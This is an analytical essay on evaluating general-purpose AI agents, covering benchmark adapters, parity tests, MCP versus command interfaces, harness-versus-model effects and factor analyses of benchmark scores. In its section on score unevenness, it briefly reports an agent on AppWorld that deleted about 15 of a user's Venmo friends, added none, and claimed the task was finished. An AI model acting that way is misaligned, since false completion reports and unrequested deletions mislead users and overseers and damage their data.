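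The experiment needs an agent that can run on both the original benchmark and its Harbor version. Some benchmarks already use an agent that Harbor supports. If a benchmark was designed for a model without an agent, the team adds a command-line agent to a copy of the original. If it has its own agent, they try to rebuild that agent in Harbor.

This test can miss small faults. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks. The standard deviation of its score on a single run is 5 percentage points. The standard error is about 2.9 points for the mean of three runs and about 4.1 for the gap between two such means, so random variation could easily produce a gap of up to 8 points. An adapter that broke a third of the tasks would lower the score by about 17 points and almost certainly fail the test, but one that broke only five tasks would lower it by 2.5 points and usually pass.

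Noise makes the test easier to pass, because larger errors can explain a larger gap. Shi and colleagues describe parity as confirming "statistical equivalence", but their rule is weaker. To show equivalence, they would have to choose the largest acceptable gap in advance and then show that the true gap is smaller. Some samples are also small. The parity experiment for CyberGym, a security benchmark, used 10 of its 1,507 tasks.

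GAIA2 shows a more basic limit of parity experiments. All 800 of its reference solutions passed in Harbor, and the parity experiment covered 100 tasks using GAIA2's own agent. But the agents in the large evaluation probably used the adapter's second mode, which connects command-line agents to the simulated apps through MCP. If the fault was in that mode, the parity experiment could not have found it.

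The reviewers found the fault because they were looking at tasks that leading models kept failing. They wanted hard tasks, but filtering for low scores also selects broken ones. They rejected roughly a third of the hardest candidates as broken.

Parity experiments are least useful for the agents that a mixed set is supposed to test. They check whether an adapter preserves an agent's score, so the agent must be able to run on the original benchmark. A coding agent that can't hold a conversation in the original τ²-bench has no original score to compare with. Evaluators can only read its failed runs on the adapted version and judge whether the agent or the adapter was at fault.

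For the same reason, a gap between a translated score and a published one is hard to interpret. The Open Agent Leaderboard warns that its scores may differ from those on the original leaderboards because of the translation and because its agents aren't tuned for specific benchmarks. In AgentCompass, GLM-5.2 scored 15.0 points above its official figure on SWE-bench Pro, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.7 points below its official figure on the research benchmark DeepSearchQA. AgentCompass suggests that different harness versions or benchmark-specific changes may explain such gaps.

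### Should every agent use the same protocol?

The ICLR post advises against settling on one protocol for evaluation. Agents are still changing quickly, and an early standard could hold back designs that don't fit it. Evaluators may also want to test whether a protocol is any good, which they can't do if every agent has to use it.

MCP is an obvious candidate, and Li and colleagues used it for the shared tool pool in their experiments, but not every agent supports it. *Harness Engineering* (2026) examined the source code of eleven agent systems and found MCP support in eight. The developers of another, Pi, reject MCP on principle in their documentation and recommend command-line tools instead.

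An agent framework may also support only part of MCP. Besides tools, an MCP service can provide documents and prompt templates. The ICLR post found that all five agent frameworks it looked at could use the tools, but only Claude Code could use the documents. If a benchmark supplied its policy as an MCP document, the other four might never see it.

The choice of protocol can change scores a great deal. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (Shi, Pang and Li, 2026) tested six models with the same actions in two forms, as MCP tools and as typed commands. The same program carried out the actions either way. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, Qwen3-14B scored 20.1 with MCP and 56.7 with commands. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, it scored slightly higher with MCP, at 64.4 against 59.5. Requiring either protocol would have lowered this model's score on one of the two benchmarks. Four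 of the six models are fairly small, though, and stronger models may be less sensitive to the protocol.

In a further experiment, Shi, Pang and Li had Gemini-2.5-Flash choose an action first and then write it in the required format. The model could correct a formatting error without choosing again. Its score rose in all six combinations of environment and interface, by up to 9.0 points, so some of its earlier failures had apparently come from formatting errors rather than bad choices of action.

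The main argument for a single protocol is that it makes comparisons cleaner. If one agent uses MCP and another writes Python, a gap between their scores might come from how the benchmark was translated for each. UniACE also keeps the harness the same, so only the model changes.

But a fixed harness may suit some models better than others. In τ-bench's original setup, GPT-4o completed 61.2% of the retail tasks and GPT-3.5-Turbo 20.0%. In UniACE, the older GPT-3.5-Turbo completed 55.7% and GPT-4o 28.7%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's longer outputs delayed its tool calls or broke their format. If so, the comparison was a poor guide to which model is better at customer service, even though both worked under the same conditions. Zhu and colleagues argue that evaluators should state the harness as one of the conditions behind a score, and they do not claim that their own is neutral.

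Alier Forment and colleagues found that agents often ignored the protocol that evaluators assigned. For the MCP runs, the researchers removed the command line's access to the code-hosting service, so that any attempt to reach it that way would visibly fail. They also recorded which tools each agent called.

A single protocol seems better for comparing models, as long as evaluators report it with the scores, but native interfaces seem better for comparing general-purpose agents. An agent's usual way of acting is part of its harness, so replacing it means testing a different agent. With native interfaces, however, the quality of each translation affects the results. Evaluators could estimate the size of this effect by running a few agents that support both MCP and commands on the same tasks both ways.

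## Does an agent that was not tailored keep its performance across task types?

The most direct test so far is the Open Agent Leaderboard, launched in May 2026. It combines five harnesses with five models and runs them on six benchmarks, without adjusting any harness to suit a benchmark. The harnesses are Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product; OpenAI Solo, a thin harness based on OpenAI's agent-building toolkit; Smolagent, which acts by writing Python code; ReAct, a simple loop in which the model reasons, calls a tool and reads the result; and ReAct with tool shortlisting added.

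The table shows the top five entries. The last column divides the cost per task by the success rate.

| Harness | Model | Tasks completed | Cost per task | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Solo | Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | $8.54 | $11.70 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.5 | 67% | $8.03 | $11.99 |
| Smolagent | Claude Opus 4.5 | 66% | $4.39 | $6.65 |
| ReAct + shortlisting | Gemini 3 Pro | 62% | $0.66 | $1.06 |
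| ReAct + shortlisting | Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% | $3.78 | $6.10 |

Four of these agents use the same model, but their success rates range from 62% to 73%, and the most expensive costs more than twice as much per task as the cheapest. Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, did not get the best result from Anthropic's model. The post gives no margins of error, so the one-point gap between Claude Code and Smolagent means little.

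The developers still think that the choice of model matters more than the choice of harness. The two open-weight models (which anyone can download), DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, trailed the leading closed models by 18 to 29 percentage points on average. But the 11-point spread among harnesses may understate how much the harness matters, because it covers only entries that reached the top five and so leaves out Opus 4.5 with plain ReAct.

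Shortlisting tools raised the scores of every model the developers tested and made some combinations usable that otherwise failed. It doesn't count as tailoring, because the harness applies the same procedure to every benchmark. But it probably helps much more with AppWorld's 457 functions than with an airline's dozen tools, so most of a general component's benefit can still come from one benchmark.

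Failed runs cost 20% to 54% more than successful ones, so when an agent completes 67% of its tasks, 37% to 43% of the money goes to failed runs.

### How even are the scores?

An agent can have a high average without doing well on every kind of task. TauBench supplies half of the benchmarks in the Open Agent Leaderboard's data, so an agent that completed 90% of TauBench tasks and 56% of the others would average 73%, the same as the top entry.

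Logs of individual runs give a rough idea of how uneven the results are. The leaderboard's developers released 1,781 of these logs without grades, so Wang (2026), in *Using Braintrust to eval agentic setups from large-scale Hugging Face data*, had a model judge whether each run succeeded. The table shows the results for Claude Code with Opus 4.5.

| Benchmark | Runs | Judged successful |
|---|---|---|
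| SWE-bench | 138 | 100% |
| TauBench retail | 126 | 95% |
| TauBench telecom | 39 | 82% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 49 | 69% |
| TauBench airline | 34 | 65% |
| AppWorld | 27 | 26% |

In one AppWorld task, an agent using Opus 4.5 had to make the user's Venmo friends list match their phone contacts. It removed about 15 friends, added none, and reported that it had finished. No tool had returned an error, so a check for errors would have missed the failure.

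These percentages are not the leaderboard's scores. The judge had no access to SWE-bench's hidden tests, and a perfect score there is implausible because OpenAI's engineers found serious flaws in about 16% of the tasks. In AppWorld the judge had no access to the final database and had instructions to fail anything it could not verify, so 26% may be too low. The agent's true scores probably vary less across task types than the table suggests.

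Wang also concludes that the harness matters about seven times as much as the model, based on a regression on the judged results in which the harness accounted for 5.3% of the variation in success and the model for 0.7%. Wang further concludes that shortlisting lowers success. Both conclusions contradict those of the leaderboard's developers. But Wang's data covered the models very unevenly, with GPT-4.1 appearing only in customer service and DeepSeek and Kimi only in AppWorld and SWE-bench. Errors by the judge could also favour some harnesses, since a harness that prints its test results is easier to verify. The leaderboard's own results are better evidence on both points because they don't depend on this judge.

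### General agents against the best specialised ones

The Open Agent Leaderboard also compares general agents with specialised ones. For each benchmark, it compares the highest score from any of its general agents with the top score on that benchmark's original leaderboard. It reports that general agents matched or beat the specialised ones on most of the benchmarks.

The comparison doesn't quite support the developers' view that a single agent can increasingly handle many kinds of work, because the best general agent may be a different one on each benchmark. Suppose one general agent completes 80% of coding tasks and 40% of customer-service tasks, and another does the reverse. If the best specialised agent in each field completes 80%, a general agent matches it in each field, but no single general agent matches the specialists in both.

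The comparison also mixes the effect of tailoring with the effect of newer models. Suppose a specialised agent with an older model scores 60 points, of which tailoring adds 10, and a newer model would add 15. An untailored agent with the newer model would then score 65, beating the specialised agent even though tailoring would raise its own score to 75. This could have happened on AppWorld, where the public leaderboard includes entries that use GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

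The result is still useful to a company choosing between existing products, since it suggests that a general agent with a strong model may do as well as an older specialised system. But a developer deciding whether to tailor an agent needs a comparison in which both agents use the same model.

### The same model in tailored and generalist harnesses

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL) includes such a comparison. Its researchers surveyed 30 agent benchmarks and chose nine. Only two of those had ever been run with the same harness on four or more of the models they wanted to test. They then ran 21,730 rollouts with nine models, which cost about $40,000.

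Most of the harnesses came from earlier work on the benchmark they were tested on. CORE-Agent's prompts, for example, direct it toward reproducing the results of scientific papers, which is the task in CORE-Bench Hard. SWE-Agent has a special interface for editing code. The researchers also built a generalist harness with general-purpose tools and prompts, and ran it unchanged on CORE-Bench Hard, SWE-bench Verified Mini and the τ-bench airline tasks.

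The researchers compared tailored and generalist harnesses on only two of these three benchmarks, because they had to discard the tailored τ-bench harness after finding benchmark examples in its prompts. They made 12 comparisons on each benchmark, since three of the nine models ran at two levels of reasoning effort. CORE-Agent beat the generalist harness in 9 of the 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, and SWE-Agent beat it in 11 of the 12 on SWE-bench Verified Mini. The generalist harness was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons, but the researchers describe its loss of accuracy as substantial.

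The software result is the stronger of the two. If two harnesses were equally good and the runs were independent, there would be about a 15% chance that either one would win at least 9 of 12 runs, but only about a 0.6% chance that either would win at least 11. The runs aren't fully independent, because some use the same model twice, so the evidence is a little weaker than these figures suggest.

HAL found that generalist agents performed worse than task-specific ones, but the Open Agent Leaderboard did not. The results differ partly because HAL kept the model the same. But later results on CORE-Bench Hard suggest that the choice of generalist harness also matters a lot.

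#### A better general harness

HAL's website lists results for two Anthropic models on the pages *Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025)* and *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*, and results with Anthropic's coding harness on the page *Claude Code*. Together, these pages allow a comparison of three harnesses. The costs are for the whole benchmark.

| Harness | Opus 4.1 | Cost | Opus 4.5 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
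| CORE-Agent (tailored) | 51.1% | $412 | 42.2% | $169 |
| HAL Generalist | 35.6% | $375 | 33.3% | $127 |
| Claude Code | 42.2% | $332 | 77.8% | $87 |

With Opus 4.1, the tailored harness, CORE-Agent, did best. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat CORE-Agent by 36 points at about half the cost, although it was not built for CORE-Bench. HAL's generalist harness still came last. The Opus 4.5 results therefore suggest that tailoring helps if CORE-Agent is compared only with HAL's generalist harness, and the opposite if it is compared only with Claude Code.

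With Opus 4.1, CORE-Agent leads Claude Code by four of the benchmark's 45 tasks, which could easily be chance. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code leads by 16 tasks, which is very unlikely to be chance. In December 2025 Sayash Kapoor, one of HAL's leaders, announced on HAL's *Insights* page that Opus 4.5 with Claude Code had solved CORE-Bench, after manual grading put its score at 95.5%.

It isn't clear why Claude Code helped the newer model so much more. CORE-Agent's prompts were written when models were weaker and may now hinder newer ones. Anthropic may also have trained Opus 4.5 to work well in Claude Code. In that case, the model was fitted to its harness even though the agent wasn't tailored to the benchmark, and another company's model might gain less from switching to Claude Code.

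HAL found a similar dependence on the model in web navigation. On Online Mind2Web, Claude models did better with the Browser-Use harness, while OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct. Both harnesses were built for using websites, so even a tailored harness may suit only some models.

The label "generalist" also covers harnesses of very different quality. HAL built its generalist harness with smolagents, the same framework used by the Smolagent entry that came third on the Open Agent Leaderboard. Two harnesses built on the same framework can still have different prompts, tools and limits, and these two were also tested with different models.

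HAL's generalist harness sometimes outperformed a specialized one. On GAIA, the research benchmark, Opus 4.1 scored 28.5% in a harness built for web research. In the generalist harness, the same model with high reasoning effort scored 68.5%, for less than half the cost. The difference in reasoning effort makes the comparison imperfect, but it's unlikely to explain a 40-point gap, since HAL found that greater effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons.

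Claude Code's success on CORE-Bench is only modest evidence that it can handle many kinds of task. Reproducing a paper's results mostly means installing software, running code and fixing errors, which is close to what Claude Code was built for. Evaluators need tasks such as the airline conversations to find out how far its competence extends beyond programming.

### Small agents at low cost

Specialised agents are often large and expensive to run. A simple general agent may score nearly as well for much less money. The ICLR post gives an example from ASTA Bench, a set of scientific research tasks.

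| Agent | Score | Cost per task | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASTA-v0 (specialised) | 53% | $3.40 | Over 13,000 |
| ReAct (general) | 44% | $0.31 | 358 |

ReAct reached 83% of the overall score of ASTA-v0, a specialised agent, at 9% of the cost. In the benchmark's section on understanding scientific literature, ReAct scored 53% and ASTA-v0 scored 62%. Two other specialised systems, however, scored much lower: Asta Paper Finder scored 21% and OpenAI Deep Research scored 19%.

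The agents in these comparisons also ran on different models. ReAct used GPT-5, while ASTA-v0 used a mixture of five older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet. A newer model might have widened ASTA-v0's lead. Some of the low scores may also reflect the use of paper-finding tools on tests of literature understanding, which involves more than finding papers.

The post's other example is better controlled, because SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent both used Claude 4 Sonnet. Their nearly equal scores on SWE-bench show that much of SWE-agent's machinery was unnecessary for that model, but a small harness isn't necessarily a general one. The benchmark tested mini-SWE-agent on software repair, the job it was built for. HAL's generalist harness, which had to work on other jobs too, scored lower than SWE-Agent in almost every run.

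Whether ASTA-v0's extra points are worth the money depends on what a failure costs the company deploying it. If the company treats the ASTA Bench scores as success rates, ASTA-v0 would complete nine more tasks in every hundred for an extra $309, or about $34 per additional success. That is cheap if each failure wastes an afternoon of a scientist's time, but expensive if someone can spot a bad answer at once and run the agent again.

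### When the agent has every domain's tools

The experiments described so far helped the agent by giving it only the tools for the current task. In General AgentBench, Li and colleagues instead offered models the tools of seven benchmarks at once. All seven benchmarks stay running, so if an agent calls a coding tool during a search task, the tool works normally but probably returns a useless result.

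Performance typically fell by 10% to 30% across the ten models, but the loss varied widely between benchmarks, as the results for three of them show. In each pair, the first number is the score with only that benchmark's tools, and the second is the score with all the tools.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 45.0 → 27.4 | 10.0 → 8.9 | 16.2 → 23.1 |
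| WebVoyager (using websites) | 76.4 → 61.5 | 49.0 → 46.2 | 45.0 → 56.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 40.0 → 36.0 | 26.0 → 26.0 | 55.0 → 54.0 |
| Terminal-Bench | 48.8 → 41.3 | 27.5 → 27.5 | 45.6 → 45.0 |
| MathHay (calculations from long documents) | 64.0 → 64.0 | 61.3 → 24.0 | 32.0 → 36.0 |
| τ²-bench | 60.0 → 32.0 | 50.0 → 46.0 | 49.0 → 48.0 |
| MCP-Bench (tasks with many real tools) | 95.9 → 59.1 | 81.6 → 67.2 | 96.1 → 72.9 |

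GPT-5 had the highest average both before and after the change, but it lost nearly half its score in customer service. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores barely changed on most benchmarks, but it lost more than 60% of its score on MathHay. That benchmark provides no tools of its own, so the agent only had to read the documents and ignore the tool list.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's published average fell by 7%, from 48.4 to 45.0, but the two averages appear to be calculated differently. The 48.4 matches a simple mean of the seven benchmarks, while the 45.0 matches a mean of four broader domains, the method used for GPT-5's averages. Using either method for both conditions gives a loss of less than 1%. With the extra tools, Sonnet 4.5's gains on the two search benchmarks offset a 24% loss on MCP-Bench.

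Qwen3-Next, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 also gained on WebVoyager. According to Li and colleagues, most of the borrowed tools behind the gains on search came from MCP-Bench, and many dealt with the same subjects as the search questions. A different collection of benchmarks might have supplied no useful tools, so the gains show that some agents can benefit when tools happen to match the questions, but not that a longer list of tools generally helps with research.

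#### Confusion or a longer prompt?

The full list of tools could lower scores by leading an agent to choose a tool from the wrong domain, or by distracting it with long descriptions even when it chooses correctly. To distinguish these effects, Li and colleagues counted how often Gemini 2.5 Flash called tools from outside a task's own benchmark. About 40% of its calls on τ²-bench and 50% on WebVoyager were to outside tools, compared with about 5% on SWE-bench. They conclude that choosing the wrong tools explains most of the loss on τ²-bench and WebVoyager, and that the longer prompt is a more likely explanation on SWE-bench.

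They also shortened the list for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the tool-use benchmarks. They first cut the descriptions to one line each, then removed them altogether, and finally removed tools that no successful run had used. This reduced the list from 42,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads) to 24,000, but the score rose only from 34.8% to 35.5%.

The researchers take this as evidence that length accounts for little of the loss. But the last step should also have reduced confusion, and it made no clear difference. The experiment used one model and applied the same filter to every task. A harness that selects a new shortlist for each task could remove many more irrelevant tools and might recover more of the lost score.

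A model's ability to read long texts doesn't explain its losses well. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average of the ten models on three tests of long-text reading, at 68.8, but lost 27% of its General AgentBench score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 48.8 on the reading tests and lost almost nothing overall. On those tests, a model gives one answer about a fixed text, while an agent has to keep making decisions as tool results accumulate.

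The losses in General AgentBench are separate from the performance loss that HAL measured for general agents, because neither General AgentBench condition used a harness tailored to one benchmark. The Open Agent Leaderboard's setup is closer to installing the same agent separately in each department of a company, while General AgentBench's is closer to using one personal assistant for whatever the user asks next.

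### Evidence from newer models

These experiments all used models that are old as of December 2026. Newer models could need less tailoring, because they can infer what a tailored prompt would have contained. Xu's experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol gives some support for this, since an improved harness made little difference except on BrowseComp-Plus. The original harness could not shorten its search history there, and a better model does not remove that kind of limit.

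More evaluators now publish results comparing general-purpose harnesses. In May 2026 InternLM released a version of its WildClawBench that runs the same model on the same 60 tasks in four harnesses, including Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex CLI. This comparison can show which harness works best with a model, but without a tailored harness it can't show how much performance is lost by using a general-purpose one.

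Recent results also show coding agents struggling outside software. Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved* includes MBABench 2.0, in which agents build financial models in spreadsheets. GPT-6 Astra, running in Codex, passed 15.8% of the 101 tasks, and Claude Fable 5.1, running in Claude Code, passed 7.9%. On Senior SWE-bench, a set of difficult software tasks, the same two models scored 36.8% and 34.7%.

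The drop from software to spreadsheets may only mean that the spreadsheet tasks are harder. The gap between the two agents on spreadsheets is more interesting because they are nearly level on software, but it is 16 tasks against 8, which could still be chance. It would be useful to test a third agent built for financial models. If it also passed only about 16%, the tasks would be hard for everyone. If it passed 50%, the coding agents would be performing much worse because they were working outside their field.

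## Do different task types measure different abilities?

To find out whether different tasks measure different abilities, researchers collect the scores of many models or agents on many benchmarks and check how often the same ones score highest. If the agents that are best at repairing software are nearly always best at rebooking flights, even though the two tasks seem to call for different skills, an evaluator might run only the cheaper test and infer the other result.

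### From a score table to a general factor

These are invented scores for five agents.

| Agent | Coding | Research | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 | 45 |
| B | 30 | 20 | 40 |
| C | 40 | 30 | 50 |
| D | 50 | 50 | 55 |
| E | 60 | 40 | 60 |

The columns have different averages and spreads, so researchers *standardise* each score by subtracting the column's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The result is the number of standard deviations an agent is above or below the mean. Pearson's *correlation* between two benchmarks is the average product of their standardised scores. It is 1 if the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Spearman's rank correlation is the same calculation with ranks in place of scores. In this table, both correlations are 0.9 for coding and research, 0.9 for coding and conversation, and 0.8 for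 research and conversation.

*Principal component analysis* looks for the weighted sum of the standardised columns that varies most from agent to agent. This sum is the first component. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Mathematically, the weights are the eigenvectors of the table of correlations, and each eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the variance of one component:

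$$R=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.9&0.9\\0.9&1&0.8\\0.9&0.8&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \lambda = 2.73,\ 0.20,\ 0.07.$$

The eigenvalues add up to the number of benchmarks, so the first component accounts for 2.73/3, or 91%, of the variance. Its three weights are nearly equal, so it is close to a plain average. The second component accounts for 7% and is the research score minus the conversation score. It separates B and D, which are relatively better at research, from A and E.

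A *general factor* is a single dimension, like this first component, that gives every benchmark a positive weight and accounts for most of the differences in scores. The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed one for human intelligence in 1904. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the first component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance in human tests.

Even a table of random scores has a first component, and it can be large when there are few agents. Researchers therefore use *parallel analysis*, in which they shuffle each benchmark's scores among the agents many times to break any link between benchmarks. They keep a component only if its eigenvalue is larger than the corresponding eigenvalue in 95% of the shuffled tables.

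### Harbor's 54 benchmarks

Most studies of this kind compare models, but for Harbor, Shi and colleagues compared agents, varying both the model and the harness. They used eight models: three from OpenAI (GPT-5.4, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano), three from Anthropic (Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6) and two from Google (Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro). Each model ran in Terminus-2, a command-line harness that works with any company's models, and in its developer's harness (Codex, Claude Code or Gemini CLI). The resulting 16 agents attempted each of 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks three times, which cost more than $300,000.

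One component accounted for 67.1% of the variance in the benchmark scores. The second accounted for 10.1% and completely separated the eight agents using the Terminus-2 harness from the eight using their developers' harnesses. No other component reached 6%. When the researchers used only the Terminus-2 agents, the first component's share rose to 73.7%.

The team also hid half of each agent's scores and predicted them from the rest. Predictions based only on each benchmark's average were typically off by 11.7 percentage points, while a method that used scores from the other benchmarks was off by 6.3. Scores were much easier to predict on some benchmarks than on others. The typical error was 0.4 points for HumanEvalFix, which involves repairing short functions, but 20.2 for FinanceAgent, which asks about company filings, and 22.1 for ResearchCodeBench, which involves writing code from research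 papers.

#### Are twelve benchmarks enough?

To find out how many benchmarks add something new, Shi and colleagues chose them one at a time, each time picking the one least correlated with those already chosen. After 12, every remaining benchmark had a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with one of the 12. SWE-bench Verified was the first of these redundant benchmarks. They conclude that the 12 approximate the other rankings well.

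However, if scores are roughly normally distributed, two benchmarks with a correlation of 0.7 put only about three-quarters of pairs of agents in the same order. The 16 agents make 120 pairs, so the two benchmarks would rank about 30 of those pairs in opposite orders.

The 12 benchmarks also don't necessarily test 12 separate abilities, because this method favours noisy benchmarks. The first pick was CodePDE, which has only five tasks, and SLDBench, with eight, is also among the 12. A ranking from so few tasks depends heavily on luck, which weakens its correlation with other rankings. The second pick was LiveCodeBench, where leading models already score close to the maximum, so small accidental differences may decide their order.

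On single tasks, the first component accounted for only 32% of the variance. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that averaging over a benchmark hides independent dimensions. Some of the remaining variance must be noise, however, because three attempts at a task give a very rough estimate of an agent's chance of success. One ranking therefore can't describe results on individual tasks, but the 32% figure doesn't show how much of the remaining variance comes from differences in ability.

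#### Models and harnesses

The researchers then estimated how many points each model and each harness adds on average, after adjusting for the difficulty of each benchmark. The strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, added 45.1 points more than the weakest, GPT-5-nano. That gap is 5.2 times the 8.7-point gap between the best harness, Codex, and the worst, Terminus-2.

That ratio depends on which models are in the study. GPT-5-nano is a small, cheap model that few people would consider as an alternative to Gemini 3.1 Pro. The estimates for the three companies' flagship models span only 10.6 points, from GPT-5.4 to Gemini 3.1 Pro. For someone choosing among those three, the harness matters almost as much as the model.

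The harness estimates are averages over all 54 benchmarks, so gains on some can offset losses on others. The separation on the second component suggests that harnesses change the pattern of scores, which fits Hardy and colleagues' earlier finding that harnesses differ a lot in which tasks they suit.

#### What Harbor left out

Harbor's evaluation covered only one of the six benchmarks on the Open Agent Leaderboard, SWE-bench. It left out BrowseComp-Plus, AppWorld and the whole τ-bench family, and many of its 54 benchmarks consist of ordinary exam questions. The results are good evidence that coding, science, mathematics and general knowledge share one dimension of ability, but they don't show whether serving a customer under written rules shares it too.

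### Do the same models lead everywhere?

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 12 benchmarks from Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, including Terminal-Bench and the τ³-bench banking tasks. Scores on all 12 were available for 96 configurations, each a model at one level of reasoning effort. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, the first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance, and parallel analysis kept only one factor.

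Four of the benchmarks, including the banking tasks, are meant to resemble paid work, but Zhu found that these four don't form a factor of their own. This doesn't rule out a separate ability to deal with customers. A factor is something that several benchmarks share, so if only one benchmark tests an ability, factor analysis can't distinguish it from noise.

Zhu also hid each of the four benchmarks in turn and predicted its scores from the other 11. With the linear methods that fit best, three factors predicted the scores better than one. The improvement in squared error was about 4% of the variance in a score, and its 95% interval excluded zero. With methods based on decision trees, the single factor did better. The scores therefore seem to contain only a little information beyond a general factor.

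Epoch AI compared benchmarks in mathematics, coding, reasoning and a mixed category. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones. A model's rank on a mathematics benchmark therefore predicts its rank on a coding benchmark nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics benchmark. Epoch AI uses this agreement to justify its Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single score.

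Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, gathered published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, although more than three-quarters of the model-benchmark pairs had no score. They found that two numbers per model are enough to reproduce most of the scores. Results on five benchmarks predicted the rest with a median error of 3.93 points. The five cover science questions, expert questions, contest programming, general knowledge and visual puzzles, and none is an agent benchmark.

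A median error of about four points is small enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but it is too large for choosing among the leaders. The top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified were less than four points apart in September 2026.

#### A component that looks like Claude

*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, also from Epoch AI, looks at what remains after the general factor. The first component accounts for about half the variance in its data, and a smaller second component is borderline statistically significant. This second component has positive weights for tests of office work and computer use, such as The Agent Company and OSWorld, and negative weights for video understanding, visual puzzles and the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems.

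The five highest-scoring models on the second component are all versions of Claude, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* links this to Anthropic's focus on agentic coding. If that is right, the component reflects what one company chose to work on, and agentic work and mathematics can improve separately when a developer concentrates on one.

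The evidence for this component is weak. Its significance is borderline, and many scores were missing. Epoch AI filled the gaps using the five most similar models, which probably makes models look more alike than they are. That could inflate the general factor and hide smaller ones.

### How much of the factor is release date?

Later models are better than earlier ones at almost everything. Epoch AI gives the example of METR's time-horizon test, which estimates the length of task a model can handle and covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Models that far apart rank the same way on nearly any benchmark, so their scores on different benchmarks correlate strongly whether or not the benchmarks have anything else in common.

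To remove this effect, researchers predict each model's score from its release date and analyse only the difference between the predicted and actual scores. Krakauer did this for 19 models on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations between pairs of benchmarks stayed positive.

In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half of the differences between models on the general factor. Removing the effect of release date cut the factor's share of the variance that benchmarks have in common from 74.5% to 59.6%. Zhu had predicted a drop of at least 15 points before the analysis, and the drop was 14.9, so the prediction failed.

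A weaker general factor therefore remains among models of the same age. Zhu points out that newer models really are more capable, so the part linked to date isn't just noise. The unadjusted figure is appropriate for describing six years of progress, but a company choosing an agent today is comparing products released within a few months of each other, so the adjusted figure is closer to what it needs.

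### Where the correlations weaken

Krakauer argues that the general factor has been weakening since early 2024. The evidence comes from four older benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K and MATH (mathematics), and HumanEval (programming).

| Models released | Number of models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
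| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer attributes the fall to specialisation, as some developers began to build models that reason at length before answering. But four models are too few to establish this. In Krakauer's shuffling test with seven models, the first component reached 64% in one shuffled table out of twenty, even though shuffling had removed every link between the benchmarks. This would happen more often with four models. Krakauer acknowledges that parallel analysis can't be applied to such a small group and calls the result descriptive.

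The choice of benchmarks may also have lowered the correlations. By late 2024, the leading models scored close to the maximum on several of these tests. When every model scores about 95%, much of their ranking is due to chance, so correlations fall even if the models' abilities are as closely linked as before.

Krakauer also removed the first component from the five-benchmark data and looked at what was left. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, which Krakauer interprets as models trading one ability for another. However, the method itself would produce an average close to this. The first component is nearly a plain average of the five benchmarks, so after its removal each model's five remainders $r_1,\dots,r_5$ add up to about zero. If they all have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, then

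$$0 \approx \mathrm{Var}(r_1+\dots+r_5) = 5\sigma^2 + 20\bar\rho\,\sigma^2,$$

which gives $\bar\rho \approx -0.25$ whether or not there are any trade-offs. The positive correlations are more informative. MATH still correlated at 0.59 with GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and GSM8K at 0.53 with HumanEval. These pairs may share something beyond the general factor, but parallel analysis did not confirm a second component.

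#### Static tests and agent tasks

Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025) pose a stronger challenge in *APTBench*. They asked whether developers can tell early in training which models will make good agents. They took the scores of about a dozen *base models*, which have not yet learned to follow instructions, on tests such as MMLU and GSM8K, and compared them with the finished models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench and the τ²-bench retail and airline tasks.

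The correlations were weak, and most were negative. Six models scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU but differed by as much as 30 points on SWE-bench Verified. GLM-4.5 scored below 80 on GSM8K, while DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi-K2 scored above 92, yet all three were about equally good at repairing software.

This seems to contradict Zeng and Papailiopoulos, who found that scores on SWE-bench Verified correlate strongly with scores on mathematics tests. But they compared finished models, while Qin and colleagues compared a base model with its finished version. Companies do a lot of training in between, and some may focus on agent tasks more than others.

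The models in APTBench also had much closer scores. Correlations usually shrink when a study covers only a narrow range. In the invented table, coding and research correlate at 0.9 across all five agents but at only 0.5 among the best three. When models all score 86 to 88 on MMLU, their MMLU scores vary too little to predict much.

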